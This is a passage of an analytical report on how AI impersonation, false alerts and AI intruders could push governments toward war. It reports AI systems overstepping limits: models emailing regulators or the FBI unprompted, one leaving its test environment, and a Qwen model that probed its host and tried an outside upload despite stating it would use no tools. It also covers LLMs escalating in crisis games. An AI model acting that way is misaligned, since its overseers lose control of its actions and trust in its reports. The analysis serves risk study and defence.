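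On 26 November 2008, gunmen from the Pakistan-based militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba began attacking Mumbai. Late on 28 November, a man called the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and said he was India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he ignored Zardari's conciliatory language and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted immediately against those behind the attacks.

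The president's office had a procedure for such calls. Staff were supposed to take down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry, involve the diplomatic mission and then call back. Dawn's sources said senior staff skipped all of these steps and put the caller through because tension was so high.

Pakistan's prime minister hurried back to the capital. The air force chief's plane flew to Delhi to fetch the foreign minister, Shah Mehmood Qureshi, who already had a seat on a flight that evening. Fighter jets patrolled with live ammunition, and a security official spoke of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border. The air force stayed on its highest alert for about 24 hours. RFE/RL reported that a diplomat who knew about the calls had told Reuters that Dawn's report was true.

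The hoax was exposed when the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, called Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had threatened Pakistan. He told her he had not spoken to Zardari. The hoaxer had also tried to reach Rice, but American checks stopped him.

Indian officials then gave conflicting accounts of the call. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008) reports that Mukherjee said he had first heard of it from "third countries", and that India had immediately told them and Pakistan that he had not made it. But The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, which draws on leaked US cables, reports that Gaitri Kumar, an official in his ministry, told American diplomats on 1 December that he had. India's national security adviser contradicted her the same day, and she corrected herself on 3 December. The American ambassador suspected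 that Kumar had known about talking points prepared in case Zardari rang, and had assumed that the two men had spoken. Rice, still worried about a war, cut short a visit to Europe and flew to both capitals.

Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, insisted the call was genuine. She said it came from a verified number at the Indian foreign ministry and that officials had cross-checked it. India replied that nobody had called from any of the ministry's numbers, and hinted that someone had manipulated the caller ID.

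A year later Dawn published an explanation that could account for the number. Unnamed Pakistani investigators said the hoaxer was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant jailed in Pakistan over the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl, and that Sheikh had a secret mobile phone with a British SIM card. They said he had first called Mukherjee's office, claiming to be Zardari. The operator did not connect him, and Indian officials began to verify the call. According to the investigators, the call that Pakistan traced to Delhi was this check, so India's attempt to verify one fake call may have helped make another look genuine.

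The identification of Sheikh is plausible but unproven. The investigators claimed that the hoaxer had also got through to the Pakistani army chief, but the army's spokesman did not believe this. They also said they had reached their conclusions within hours. If so, it is hard to explain why Rehman defended the call a week later, unless the government was covering up its embarrassment. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, also names Sheikh, but it is unclear whether he had separate evidence.

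The hoax may not have caused all of the alarm. According to Rice's memoir, quoted by NDTV, Mukherjee told her that in a real telephone conversation he had sternly told Qureshi that Pakistan was "leaving us no choice but to go to war", and that Qureshi had misunderstood him. At the time, however, Qureshi told a press conference that the conversation had been cordial, and Dawn reported that Mukherjee had described it to Rice in the same way. If Rice remembered correctly, the hoaxer, by luck or judgement, repeated something close to what the real minister had just said, which would have made him much easier to believe.

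According to USINPAC, an Indian-American lobby group, Rice had struggled to reach Mukherjee and wondered whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. He was campaigning in his constituency.

### A threat in reply to an invented story, December 2016

On 20 December 2016 the website AWD News published a story in which Israel's defence minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it sent ground troops to Syria. Scroll.in's *Fake news story about Israel threatening Pakistan with nuclear attack irks Islamabad* notes that the story attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had resigned as defence minister in May.

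Three days later Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". He often tweeted from a personal account and had not verified the story, according to The Express Tribune's *Defence minister falls for dumb internet hoax* (2016). Pakistan does not recognise Israel, so Asif had no Israeli embassy to ask, but his staff could have looked up the name of Israel's defence minister.

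Dunya News reported that Israel's defence ministry replied the next day, also on Twitter, that the reports were "entirely false". Asif later deleted his tweet. The episode seems to have done Pakistan little harm beyond embarrassment, partly because the two countries were not in a crisis. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, warns of a similar mistake during a crisis.

The story was false, but the threat it provoked came from a real minister of a nuclear-armed state. If Israel had checked who wrote the tweet, it would have confirmed that Asif wrote it. Missile crews would likewise find that a launch order from a misled president was genuine.

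An analyst at the security company FireEye later linked the website to an Iranian influence operation, according to The Express Tribune, so it was probably not a joke. Its operators could publish many false stories and wait to see who believed one, without targeting Asif in particular.

### The false Marco Rubio, 2025

In mid-June 2025 an impostor posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, under the name marco.rubio@state.gov. The impostor contacted at least three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, leaving voicemails for at least two of them and sending one a text inviting them to talk on Signal. These details come from a State Department cable of 3 July, quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. The department believed the impostor had generated both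 the voice and the text with AI, and probably wanted access to information or accounts.

The display name looked official, but ASIS International, an association of security professionals, pointed out that it was not a working email address. Signal users choose their own display names, so the name was not evidence of who owned the account. The approach was still believable because Rubio used Signal. In March he had been in a group chat about strikes on Yemen to which a colleague accidentally added a journalist.

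Goldman (2025), writing in Fortune, found no public evidence that the messages deceived any recipient. It is unclear from press reports how the State Department discovered the fake account, but the department sent its cable more than two weeks after the account was created. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* reports that the department saw no direct cyber threat to itself, though targets who fell for the messages might expose information it had shared with them. The department suggested that staff warn outside partners about fake accounts.

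The AI case did the least harm of the three, but that is weak evidence that AI impersonation is harmless. Someone trying to steal a minister's passwords has no reason to threaten war. The messages also arrived in a fairly calm period, and a voicemail gives the recipient time to think.

A live call is harder to resist. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The face and voice were apparently convincing, but Cardin grew suspicious when the man pressed him with politically loaded questions that the real Kuleba would not have asked, including one about firing long-range missiles into Russia, and he ended the call.

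### Messages that nobody asked an AI to send

An AI agent could also send a false message that no human planned. In several tests, models wrote to authorities although nobody had told them to. The results depended heavily on the models' instructions and tools.

In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at an invented drug company and could run commands and send email. The model was instructed to act boldly in service of its values and to follow its conscience even against routine procedure, but it was not asked to contact anyone outside the company. When it found evidence of a plan to falsify safety data, it wrote to the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration. The scenario was artificial, and most companies would not give a model such instructions.

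*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between models in tests of this kind. Instructions to act morally made reports to outsiders much more common. Models made fewer reports when their task was more complicated, or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow. An agent with a clear job on a military network might therefore be less likely to write to outsiders than these tests suggest, but one that had got stuck might be more likely to.

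In those scenarios the wrongdoing was real, but a simulation called Vending-Bench, published by the company Andon Labs in 2025, produced something closer to a false alarm. A Claude model with an email tool had to run a vending-machine business. It wrongly concluded that it had closed the business, mistook the usual daily fee of two dollars for theft, and emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime. The FBI never received the email because the test was entirely simulated. The model was not trying to deceive anyone, so a monitor that searched its reasoning for signs of deception might have found nothing wrong.

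Tech Brew mentions another model, which left its test environment and emailed a researcher. The email shows that the model was able to get out, but the testers may have asked it to do so and make contact, in which case the email is not evidence that it would act on its own initiative.

There appears to be no confirmed case of an AI agent deciding by itself to send a message to a foreign government. The nearest case outside tests is the Anthropic model that submitted real visa applications to the State Department. A minor case could easily have gone unnoticed, since ministries receive a lot of strange email and an official would have little reason to suspect that an agent wrote it.

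A recipient who knew that an agent had sent a message might still not know whose wishes it expressed. Several American banks say they cannot tell whether an agent that accesses an account is acting for the customer or has gone rogue, according to Greig and Smalley. A bank can at least ask the customer. If an agent in a defence ministry's email system sent a threat abroad, the recipient could ask the ministry, but officials there might need days to find out what had happened.

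### The Qwen model and the server in Beijing

A test in October 2026 shows how hard it is to infer intent from an agent's actions. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a set of tasks that Microsoft designed for AI security analysts. It asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then examined the machine it was running on and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing.

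The test environment had no connection to the outside, so the upload failed. Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls to the model, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same task again. Cohere pointed out that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could still produce up to 100 such attempts.

Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers thought training was the likelier explanation. The model might have learned to save files to Alibaba's servers by habit if Alibaba had trained it on thousands of practice tasks that stored files there, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*.

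They also criticised Cohere's follow-up tests. To find the trigger, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own network command and had it complete the command hundreds of times. In 23 to 36 per cent of the completions, the model tried to contact an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere changed the command to save a download, the share of completions that contacted an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 per cent. But a model that has to complete a network command will naturally supply an address, so these figures do not show how often it would make a connection unprompted. The original attempt is better evidence, because Cohere had not supplied the beginning of that command.

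Cohere then published its raw logs. According to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*, one sceptic who read them was convinced that the model could invent suspicious addresses, but found no proof of a back door or of an effort to hide its intentions. Cohere also had a commercial reason to publicise the result. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* notes that the company competes with Alibaba and sells its models to governments as a "sovereign" alternative.

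Even a successful upload would not have been a message to the Chinese government, because the server belonged to a company that rents out storage. That distinction is easy to overlook, and within a month two US senators cited the attempted connection in a letter to the White House about rapidly growing cyber threats.

### What AI adds to a hoax

The 2008 hoaxer apparently needed a mobile phone and some nerve, so AI cannot make such a call much easier, though it would change other things more.

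| | Human hoaxer | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little money, but his own time for every target | Little money, and hardly any human time for each extra target |
| Quality | Limited by his accent, his languages and his acting | Can copy a voice from recordings and write in the target's language, but may invent details |
| Volume | One conversation at a time | Many conversations at once |
| Persistence | Gets tired, or loses his nerve | Can keep a story going for weeks, or try again after every refusal |

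AI probably helps forgers most by improving the quality of false messages. Foreign ministers often give speeches, so recordings for cloning their voices are easy to find. The invented 2016 story named a minister who had left office seven months earlier, and a current model with a search tool would be unlikely to make that mistake.

Sending a false message to more governments raises the chance that one will believe it, but also the chance that one will expose it. Suppose each government that receives the message has a 5 per cent chance of believing it and a 20 per cent chance of reporting it to the supposed sender. If 20 governments receive it, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one believes it and a 99 per cent chance that at least one reports it. Contacting many governments still makes sense for a thief, who needs only one victim and can act before a warning spreads. Someone who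 wanted to start a war would do better to target one government during a crisis.

Persistence would help an AI system deceive a foreign government. It could spend weeks convincingly posing as a diplomat, exchanging dull and accurate messages with a minister's aide before sending a false one. A human spy could do the same, but would have to give up most of his other work. Persistence can also be dangerous in an agent that is not trying to deceive anyone. If it needed an answer from a foreign ministry and got none, it might keep writing to increasingly senior officials.

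### Which checks still work

Calling back works as well against an AI voice as against a human one, because it depends on who controls the line, not on how the caller sounds. The operator in Mukherjee's office did not need to judge whether the man sounded like Zardari before telling him that the minister would be in touch.

A call-back is reliable only if the recipient takes the number from its own records. Pakistan's procedure, as Dawn described it, ended with a call to "the given number", which could have reconnected staff with the hoaxer. The earlier steps would have protected them, since the foreign ministry knew how to reach its Indian counterpart. Caller ID is not a substitute because callers can forge it. An AI system could defeat a proper call-back only if it controlled part of the telephone network or the office being called.

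A code protects a message if both sides agreed on it beforehand and kept it secret. The Washington–Moscow hotline uses encryption, but most pairs of ministers have nothing similar. Two ministers could agree on a secret phrase when they meet. An AI model can't work out a phrase that nobody has written down, though it might trick one of the ministers into revealing it.

Evidence from outside the conversation is useful because a hoaxer has little influence over it. On 29 November 2008 India's foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, assured the American ambassador that "no one is mobilising". His word alone was weak evidence, but American intelligence could look for troop movements. AI can write a convincing threat but can't move an armoured division to the border to support it. This check is weakest when the threatened attack needs little visible preparation.

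Recognising a voice is no longer good evidence of who is calling. It might not have helped in 2008 either because, according to Kumar's corrected account, the two men had never spoken by telephone. Knowledge of private matters is somewhat better evidence, but an AI system that had read a minister's stolen emails could answer many personal questions. Odd requests can still give an impostor away, as they did with the false Kuleba, but a cautious impostor would avoid them.

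Informal messaging weakens even the checks that still work. A call to a president's office passes through an operator and, if staff follow the rules, through diplomats who can judge whether it makes sense. A Signal message goes straight to the minister's own phone, and nobody else may know that it arrived. The app's encryption stops outsiders from reading a message in transit, but it doesn't protect against an impostor who opened the account. Two users can compare a number in Signal to confirm that they are connected to each other's devices, but this helps only if they compare it in person or over a line they already trust. Busy ministers may never do so.

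The habit also makes a strange message look normal. When a secretary of state is known to discuss military strikes on Signal, a foreign minister can't dismiss a threat just because it came through a phone app. That alone would be suspicious if the United States always sent serious messages through an embassy or an official line. Warnings about impostors help, but they also give ministers a reason to ignore real messages from Rubio. Ministers could keep the convenience of apps and avoid much of the danger by treating any serious message on one as a request to talk, and calling back through the other ministry's switchboard before acting on it.

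## How a false alert or a discovered intrusion could lead to an attack

A false message does little harm if its recipients check or ignore it. It can start a war only if someone acts on it. A government might attack because it believes a falsified warning from its own systems, because it believes a false message from abroad or sees another country's forces go on alert, or because it finds an intruder in its command network and takes the intrusion for the first step of an attack.

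If an AI agent caused an attack in one of these ways while pursuing some narrow goal, this would be inadvertent escalation, in which an actor makes a conflict more severe without expecting to.

### A government that believes its own false warning

A president who believed a false missile warning might have less than ten minutes to decide, and any order he gave would be valid. He could launch, but he could also send bombers into the air, move to a safer place, or wait to see whether any warheads landed.

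A leader's choice between launching and waiting should depend on how likely the attack is to be real and how much he would lose by waiting. If his submarines could still retaliate an hour later, even a 90 per cent chance of an attack would be a poor reason to launch at once. A leader whose few missiles are all in places the enemy knows might feel that a 50 per cent chance was enough to justify launching. The same false warning would therefore be more dangerous in a small nuclear state than in the United States, especially if the supposed attacker was a neighbour whose missiles could arrive within minutes.

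The probability that an alarm signals a real attack depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand, as well as on the quality of the sensor. The following figures are illustrative. A sensor raises an alarm in 99 per cent of attacks, and also in 1 of every 10,000 hours without one, or about once every 14 months. In calm times, the leader thinks there is a 1 in 10 million chance that an attack will begin in any given hour.

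Over 10 billion calm periods there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also raise about a million false alarms, so only about 0.1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

Suppose the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000 during a crisis. Over 10 million such periods, the sensor would detect 9,900 of 10,000 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. About 91 per cent of its alarms would now be real, although the sensor is no better than before. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality then detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 9 per cent, because that sensor would miss only 1 per cent of real attacks.

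| What the two sensors show | Chance of a real attack in calm times | Chance of a real attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One raises an alarm, the other has not yet reported | 0.1% | 91% |
| One raises an alarm, the other stays silent | 0.001% | 9% |
| Both raise an alarm, and nobody can falsify both | 91% | Over 99.99% |
| Both raise an alarm, but an intruder falsifies both in 1 of 10,000 periods without an attack | 0.1% | 91% |

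If two independent sensors each raise a false alarm once in 10,000 periods, both will do so in the same period only once in 100 million, so their agreement is strong evidence of an attack. But if an intruder makes both show a false attack once in 10,000 periods, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single alarm.

A leader who knew that an intruder might be in the network would also have to doubt true warnings, because a real attack would produce the same two alarms. In calm times, his estimate of the chance of an attack would fall from 91 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so he might dismiss a real one. The intruder could cause this without falsifying anything, as long as the staff found out that it was able to.

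If the intruder waited for a crisis, and the chance that it falsified both sensors then rose to 1 in 100, two matching alarms would mean only a 9 per cent chance of a real attack. A leader who did not know about the intruder would still be almost certain that missiles were coming.

The least reliable number in the calculation is the leader's starting estimate of the chance of an attack, which is largely a guess about the other side's intentions. If he started from 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would raise his estimate to 9 per cent instead of 91. A forged threat could raise the starting estimate before any false missile appeared on a screen.

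### A false message, or forces that go on alert

A government that receives a threatening message is more likely to prepare for war than to attack at once, but these preparations are dangerous because the other side can see them.

Suppose an AI system puts a false launch report into the American warning network. Bomber crews start their engines and a command aircraft takes off. Russian officers notice this, see no reason for it, and move some of their mobile missiles out of their bases. American analysts then report that Russian launchers are moving, which seems to confirm the original warning. Intelligence is normally a good independent check on a false alarm, but here the analysts would be reporting a reaction to the alarm.

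Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, psychologist Paul Slovic and cyber policy researcher Herbert Lin describe a hypothetical exercise in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026). An AI tool accurately reports that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official takes this as a sign of possible preparations. They argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war by giving leaders more information than they can digest, even if it doesn't launch a weapon, recommend a strike or intend any harm.

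Nuclear-armed states have seen each other go on alert before. On 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 2, one step below the highest level of readiness. According to *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020), this is the only time it has done so. The United States raised its alert level worldwide again in October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, and Soviet leaders chose not to respond.

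In November 1983, NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went to higher readiness. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in charge of intelligence, noticed this and advised against raising the Western alert in response. A later review for the White House called his decision lucky but poorly informed, since he did not know how frightened some Soviet officials were.

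In 1973 and 1983, the sequence stopped because one side chose not to respond to the other's alert. A false warning from inside the network would make that choice harder. In 1983 NATO's commanders knew they were holding an exercise, but after a falsified warning, American commanders might believe they were about to be attacked, and every Russian precaution would look like part of the attack.

*Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* also warns that digital technology could let a low-level dispute jump suddenly to the strategic level, with few of the usual steps at which leaders could stop. It therefore questions the common picture of a crisis as a ladder that governments climb one rung at a time. A false alert would be such a jump, because it would look like the start of a nuclear war even if nobody had fired a weapon.

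A government might also react more nervously if it thought that AI was helping to run the other side's forces. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* tested a version of this in early 2023 with crisis games for people who had at least ten years of experience in national security. The researchers randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its security agencies, and this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. So just knowing that a rival uses AI may not make experienced people more aggressive, though these games took place before AI agents had broken into anything important, and players today might react differently.

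### An intruder in the command network

Suppose technicians find unfamiliar software on a computer used for nuclear command. It may be there to copy files, or to shut the system down when instructed. Both require much the same access, so the technicians may be unable to tell which it is meant to do. Their government then has to decide whether it has discovered spying or preparations for an attack.

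The best-known account of this danger is *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) by James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It examines networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, warn of a nuclear attack on the United States but also help defend American troops against conventional missiles. An enemy in a conventional war would therefore have a good military reason to disable them. The United States would then be less able to detect a nuclear attack, and it might conclude that this was the enemy's aim.

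Acton describes several ways in which such an attack could push a government towards nuclear weapons:

- Crisis instability: the government fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces, or its control over them, and feels pressure to use them first.
- Misinterpreted warning: it mistakes an attack with a conventional purpose for preparation for a nuclear strike.
- The damage-limitation window: it fears that it will soon be unable to protect itself, for instance because it needs the threatened satellites to guide its missile defences, and so acts while it still can.

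Misinterpreted warning is the route to an attack that best fits an AI intruder. Acton warned that a government could mistake cyber espionage against its warning system for a destructive attack. An AI agent looking for the answer to a trivial problem might leave the same traces as a spy, and the government could make the same mistake.

The concern about entanglement is older than cyberattacks. The Atlantic Council (2021) lists Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* among the most important works on the subject. Most of these arguments, including Acton's in *For Better or for Worse* (2019), start with a war already in progress. A government that found an intruder in peacetime would have much less reason to expect missiles, and it would probably repair the system and complain.

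The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on its warning or command systems. Russia's published doctrine contains a similar condition about attacks on sites that its nuclear forces need in order to respond. Both policies are meant to deter attacks, and neither treats spying as a reason for nuclear war. But officials who find unfamiliar software in these systems still have to decide whether it counts as an attack, and the policies make that decision more serious.

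They would also have historical reasons to suspect a rival government. Lindsay describes Canopy Wing, a Cold War programme the United States designed to disrupt Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through espionage, and it sent "ice-cold shivers" down their spines. He also mentions reports that the United States may have tampered with data in North Korea's missile systems. A Russian or North Korean officer who found an intruder could easily blame the United States.

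### Proving that no government sent the AI

Washington might then have to show that it had not sent the intruder, which would be very difficult. The model's country of origin is weak evidence of who sent it, since people in one country can run a model from another, and anybody can download some capable models. Even if investigators traced the agent to a company account, an intelligence agency could have used that account as cover.

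The company could hand over the agent's instructions and its written reasoning. Records showing that the agent blundered into a warning network while trying to pass a test would be fairly persuasive to an ally. A rival might reply that the records came from the suspect's own country, and that a competent spy agency would have prepared fake ones in advance. Even if the innocent government produced the order that started the test, it couldn't prove that none of its agencies had secretly ordered the intrusion.

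When an OpenAI model got into the Medicare portal, Australia had little reason to think that its American ally was preparing an attack. Between rivals in a crisis, the same intrusion would look much more threatening. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that when many AI agents and people interact during a conflict, it becomes harder to observe failures, work out who caused them and intervene. They call this the most speculative part of their argument, but OpenAI's slowness in recognising its own agents after the attack on Hugging Face gives it some support.

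Repairs could also make the government more nervous. If it disconnects an infected warning computer, it sees less of what its rival is doing. If it leaves the computer running to watch the intruder, it has to rely on data that the intruder may be able to change. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability Networked Instability* argues that networks in which a few central points process most of the information or pass on most of the orders can create incentives for deliberate escalation, because a rival has more to gain by attacking those points. It argues that complicated networks that mix nuclear and conventional functions instead raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. Reducing one risk can increase the other, for instance when designers replace a central computer with many connected ones.

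Governments could promise to stay out of each other's nuclear networks. Lindsay doubts that such promises are worth much, because cyber operations depend on deception and a government that intends to deceive can use a promise as cover. An AI agent acting by itself could also make a government that had kept its promise appear to have broken it. Acton thought the only feasible start was for each country to act alone, by making sure that its war planners and procurement officials take these risks into account. That would also help with AI intruders. If a government moved its conventional traffic off its nuclear links, anyone would have fewer ordinary reasons to be on those links, and an agent would have fewer ways in.

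### What people did in war games

There is no public record of nuclear-armed states discovering serious cyberattacks on their nuclear command during a crisis. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) therefore ran a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of an invented country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear power. The teams faced a low-intensity scenario and a separate, higher-intensity one.

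The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups and changed what each knew about cyber weaknesses:

| Group | Can attack the rival's nuclear command | Own nuclear command is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No |

They then recorded whether teams used nuclear weapons, put them on alert, gave lower-ranking officers authority to launch, handed decisions to automated systems, or attacked the rival's nuclear forces.

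Schneider and colleagues found that uncertainty and fear about a team's own vulnerability did not drive it to early nuclear use. Many earlier works had predicted that a vulnerable country would be tempted to strike first, before it lost control of its weapons. Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, warned of this during the Cold War.

The teams that could attack the other side with a cyber weapon were the more dangerous ones. The weapon made them overconfident and more willing to attack the rival's nuclear forces by other means as well. Vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower levels of command or by relying on automation. Both measures help preserve that ability if a headquarters is lost, but they leave fewer people to stop a launch caused by a false warning.

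This is the best available evidence on the discovered intruder, and it is moderately reassuring. It suggests that a government that knows its command network is weak doesn't necessarily resort to nuclear weapons. But the players knew about a weakness because it was part of the game's design. They did not discover a live intruder of unknown origin or see false missiles on their screens. The four groups also averaged only about 29 teams each, so the game could easily have missed something that happens one time in a hundred, which would be far too often where nuclear weapons are involved.

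The finding about overconfidence suggests that if AI agents make it easier to break into a rival's nuclear command, some governments may come to believe they can disarm the rival, and could start a war even if they are wrong. An attacker might also feel hurried, because it can lose access to a network as soon as the defender repairs the flaw it used to get in.

### Attempts to calculate the risk

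In 2013, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published a mathematical model of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia in the journal *Science & Global Security*. They combined how often false alarms occur, how likely staff are to resolve them in time, how often the two countries are in a crisis, and how likely a leader is to launch in response to an unresolved alarm. Public records helped them estimate how often false alarms occur, but they had to rely on assumptions about the likelihood of a launch because no leader has ever launched on a false alarm. They estimated the yearly probability of accidental war at between a small fraction of 1 per cent and several per cent.

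The wide range fairly reflects how little anyone knows. The model also treats false alarms as random events, which would be wrong for an intruder that chose when to cause one, and its range doesn't account for how often an AI system would get far enough to do so.

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) propose that governments first agree on the highest risk they will accept, and suggest keeping the chance of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million per year. The idea comes from nuclear power regulation, where American regulators set a limit of 1 in 1 million per year for a large release of radioactive material from a reactor. The 1 in 10 million figure is a target, and nobody has shown that any country meets it.

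Engineers would draw an event tree to check a system against the target. The tree might begin with an AI tool falsely reporting a threat. One branch gives the chance that a backup system corrects the error, and another the chance that an operator checks the original sensor data. If both safeguards fail, the false report reaches somebody who starts preparing recommendations for a strike. The engineers would multiply the probabilities along each path and add up the results for every event that could start such a sequence.

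People who use the method have to say which check they are relying on, which would have been useful in the case of the Chinese ship. Engineers can also add a branch for an intruder that defeats several checks at once, but they would have to guess its probability. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show how little the promise to keep a human in the loop guarantees.

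### Crises played by language models

Researchers can also study such crises by having AI models play them out. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in games where copies of a single model ran eight invented countries. Some games began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models tended to escalate, often in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The most extreme behaviour came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

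In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, published a similar experiment with three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Before each move, the model had to reflect on the situation and forecast what its opponent would do. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, praises this design because it reveals more than asking a model whether to escalate.

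At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave its opponent what it wanted, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. This is worrying because leaders responding to a missile warning face one of the shortest deadlines in government.

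These games are decent evidence about the models. How a model behaves in simulated crises would matter if a president asked it for advice in a real one. Researchers can also repeat a game many times and change one condition, such as the deadline, which they cannot do with real cabinets.

The games are much weaker evidence about governments. A model has no family in the target city and no generals who might refuse an order. It may treat the simulated crisis as a game, and it was trained on many novels and strategy books in which crises get worse. The researchers also decide which actions are available and what counts as winning. If they offer a series of increasingly severe nuclear options, a model may escalate partly because those options are available. Models also change so quickly that a result from February may not hold for the ones in use by December.

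An article in War on the Rocks criticizes some commentators for treating Payne's study as proof that military use of AI must create dangerous new routes to escalation. Payne himself was more cautious, although he called his results "sobering". *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, describes human misperception as the more likely danger.

Neither experiment tested whether the player would believe a false alert, which is the most important question about such alerts. A more useful game would show the model an alarm from one sensor, let it request a reading from a second, and sometimes falsify both. Researchers could run the same game with retired officers and compare their responses with the model's.

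### Would leaders hold back?

There are good reasons to think governments would not launch an attack over a false alert or a discovered intrusion. Officers and leaders, including Petrov in 1983 and the American duty officers in 1979 and 1980, have repeatedly doubted isolated warnings. Schneider and colleagues cite a growing body of case studies, experiments and war games that find little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. A government that discovers an intruder also has many milder options than a missile strike, such as repairs, expulsions, sanctions or a cyberattack of its own.

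Submarines give a leader the strongest reason to wait and see whether a warning of attack is real. A submarine at sea is very hard to find, so a country that has some on patrol can retaliate even after a surprise attack has destroyed its missile silos and bomber bases. The other side knows this too, so a surprise attack would be a poor plan, and a warning of one is less believable.

The risk that a false alert or a discovered intrusion leads to an attack depends on the country and the moment. Pakistan and North Korea have no established force of nuclear-armed submarines at sea to retaliate with after an attack. Submarines also need orders, and an intruder in the command network could disrupt the link that carries them. Britain partly addresses this by giving each submarine a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions in case the government is destroyed. A leader without such an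 arrangement might fear that if he waits, his weapons will survive but he will have no way to order their use.

Most recorded cases of people doubting a warning also come from calm periods. In the illustrative calculation, a leader would be right to dismiss a single alarm in calm times but not the same alarm in a crisis.

Leaders may also be less careful than the argument assumes. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists four biases that affect their decisions: overconfidence, the planning fallacy (expecting plans to go faster and better than they do), the illusion of validity (trusting a judgement because the story behind it is coherent) and the prominence effect (letting one goal crowd out the others). Authoritarian leaders have more freedom to act on these biases. The illusion of validity is especially relevant to a false alert, because a skilled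 forger would supply a story whose details all fit together.

Slovic and Lin add evidence that the number of likely deaths may restrain people less than one would hope. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. They could support either continuing the war or launching a nuclear strike on a major city, which would end it sooner with no further deaths among American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among people told it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 27.6 per cent among those told it would kill 2 million. Slovic calls this psychic numbing, because feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims.

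When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one, which would kill 2 million people, fell to 5.1 per cent. But total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent, mostly for the strike that would kill 100,000, which looked moderate by comparison.

The survey participants were members of the public, and nobody in the scenario was about to fire nuclear weapons at them, so the results are weak evidence of how a president would react to a missile warning. They do undermine the assumption that accurate information is enough, since every participant received accurate casualty figures. They also suggest that an AI planning tool could influence a decision without making any factual mistake, through its choice of which options to present side by side.

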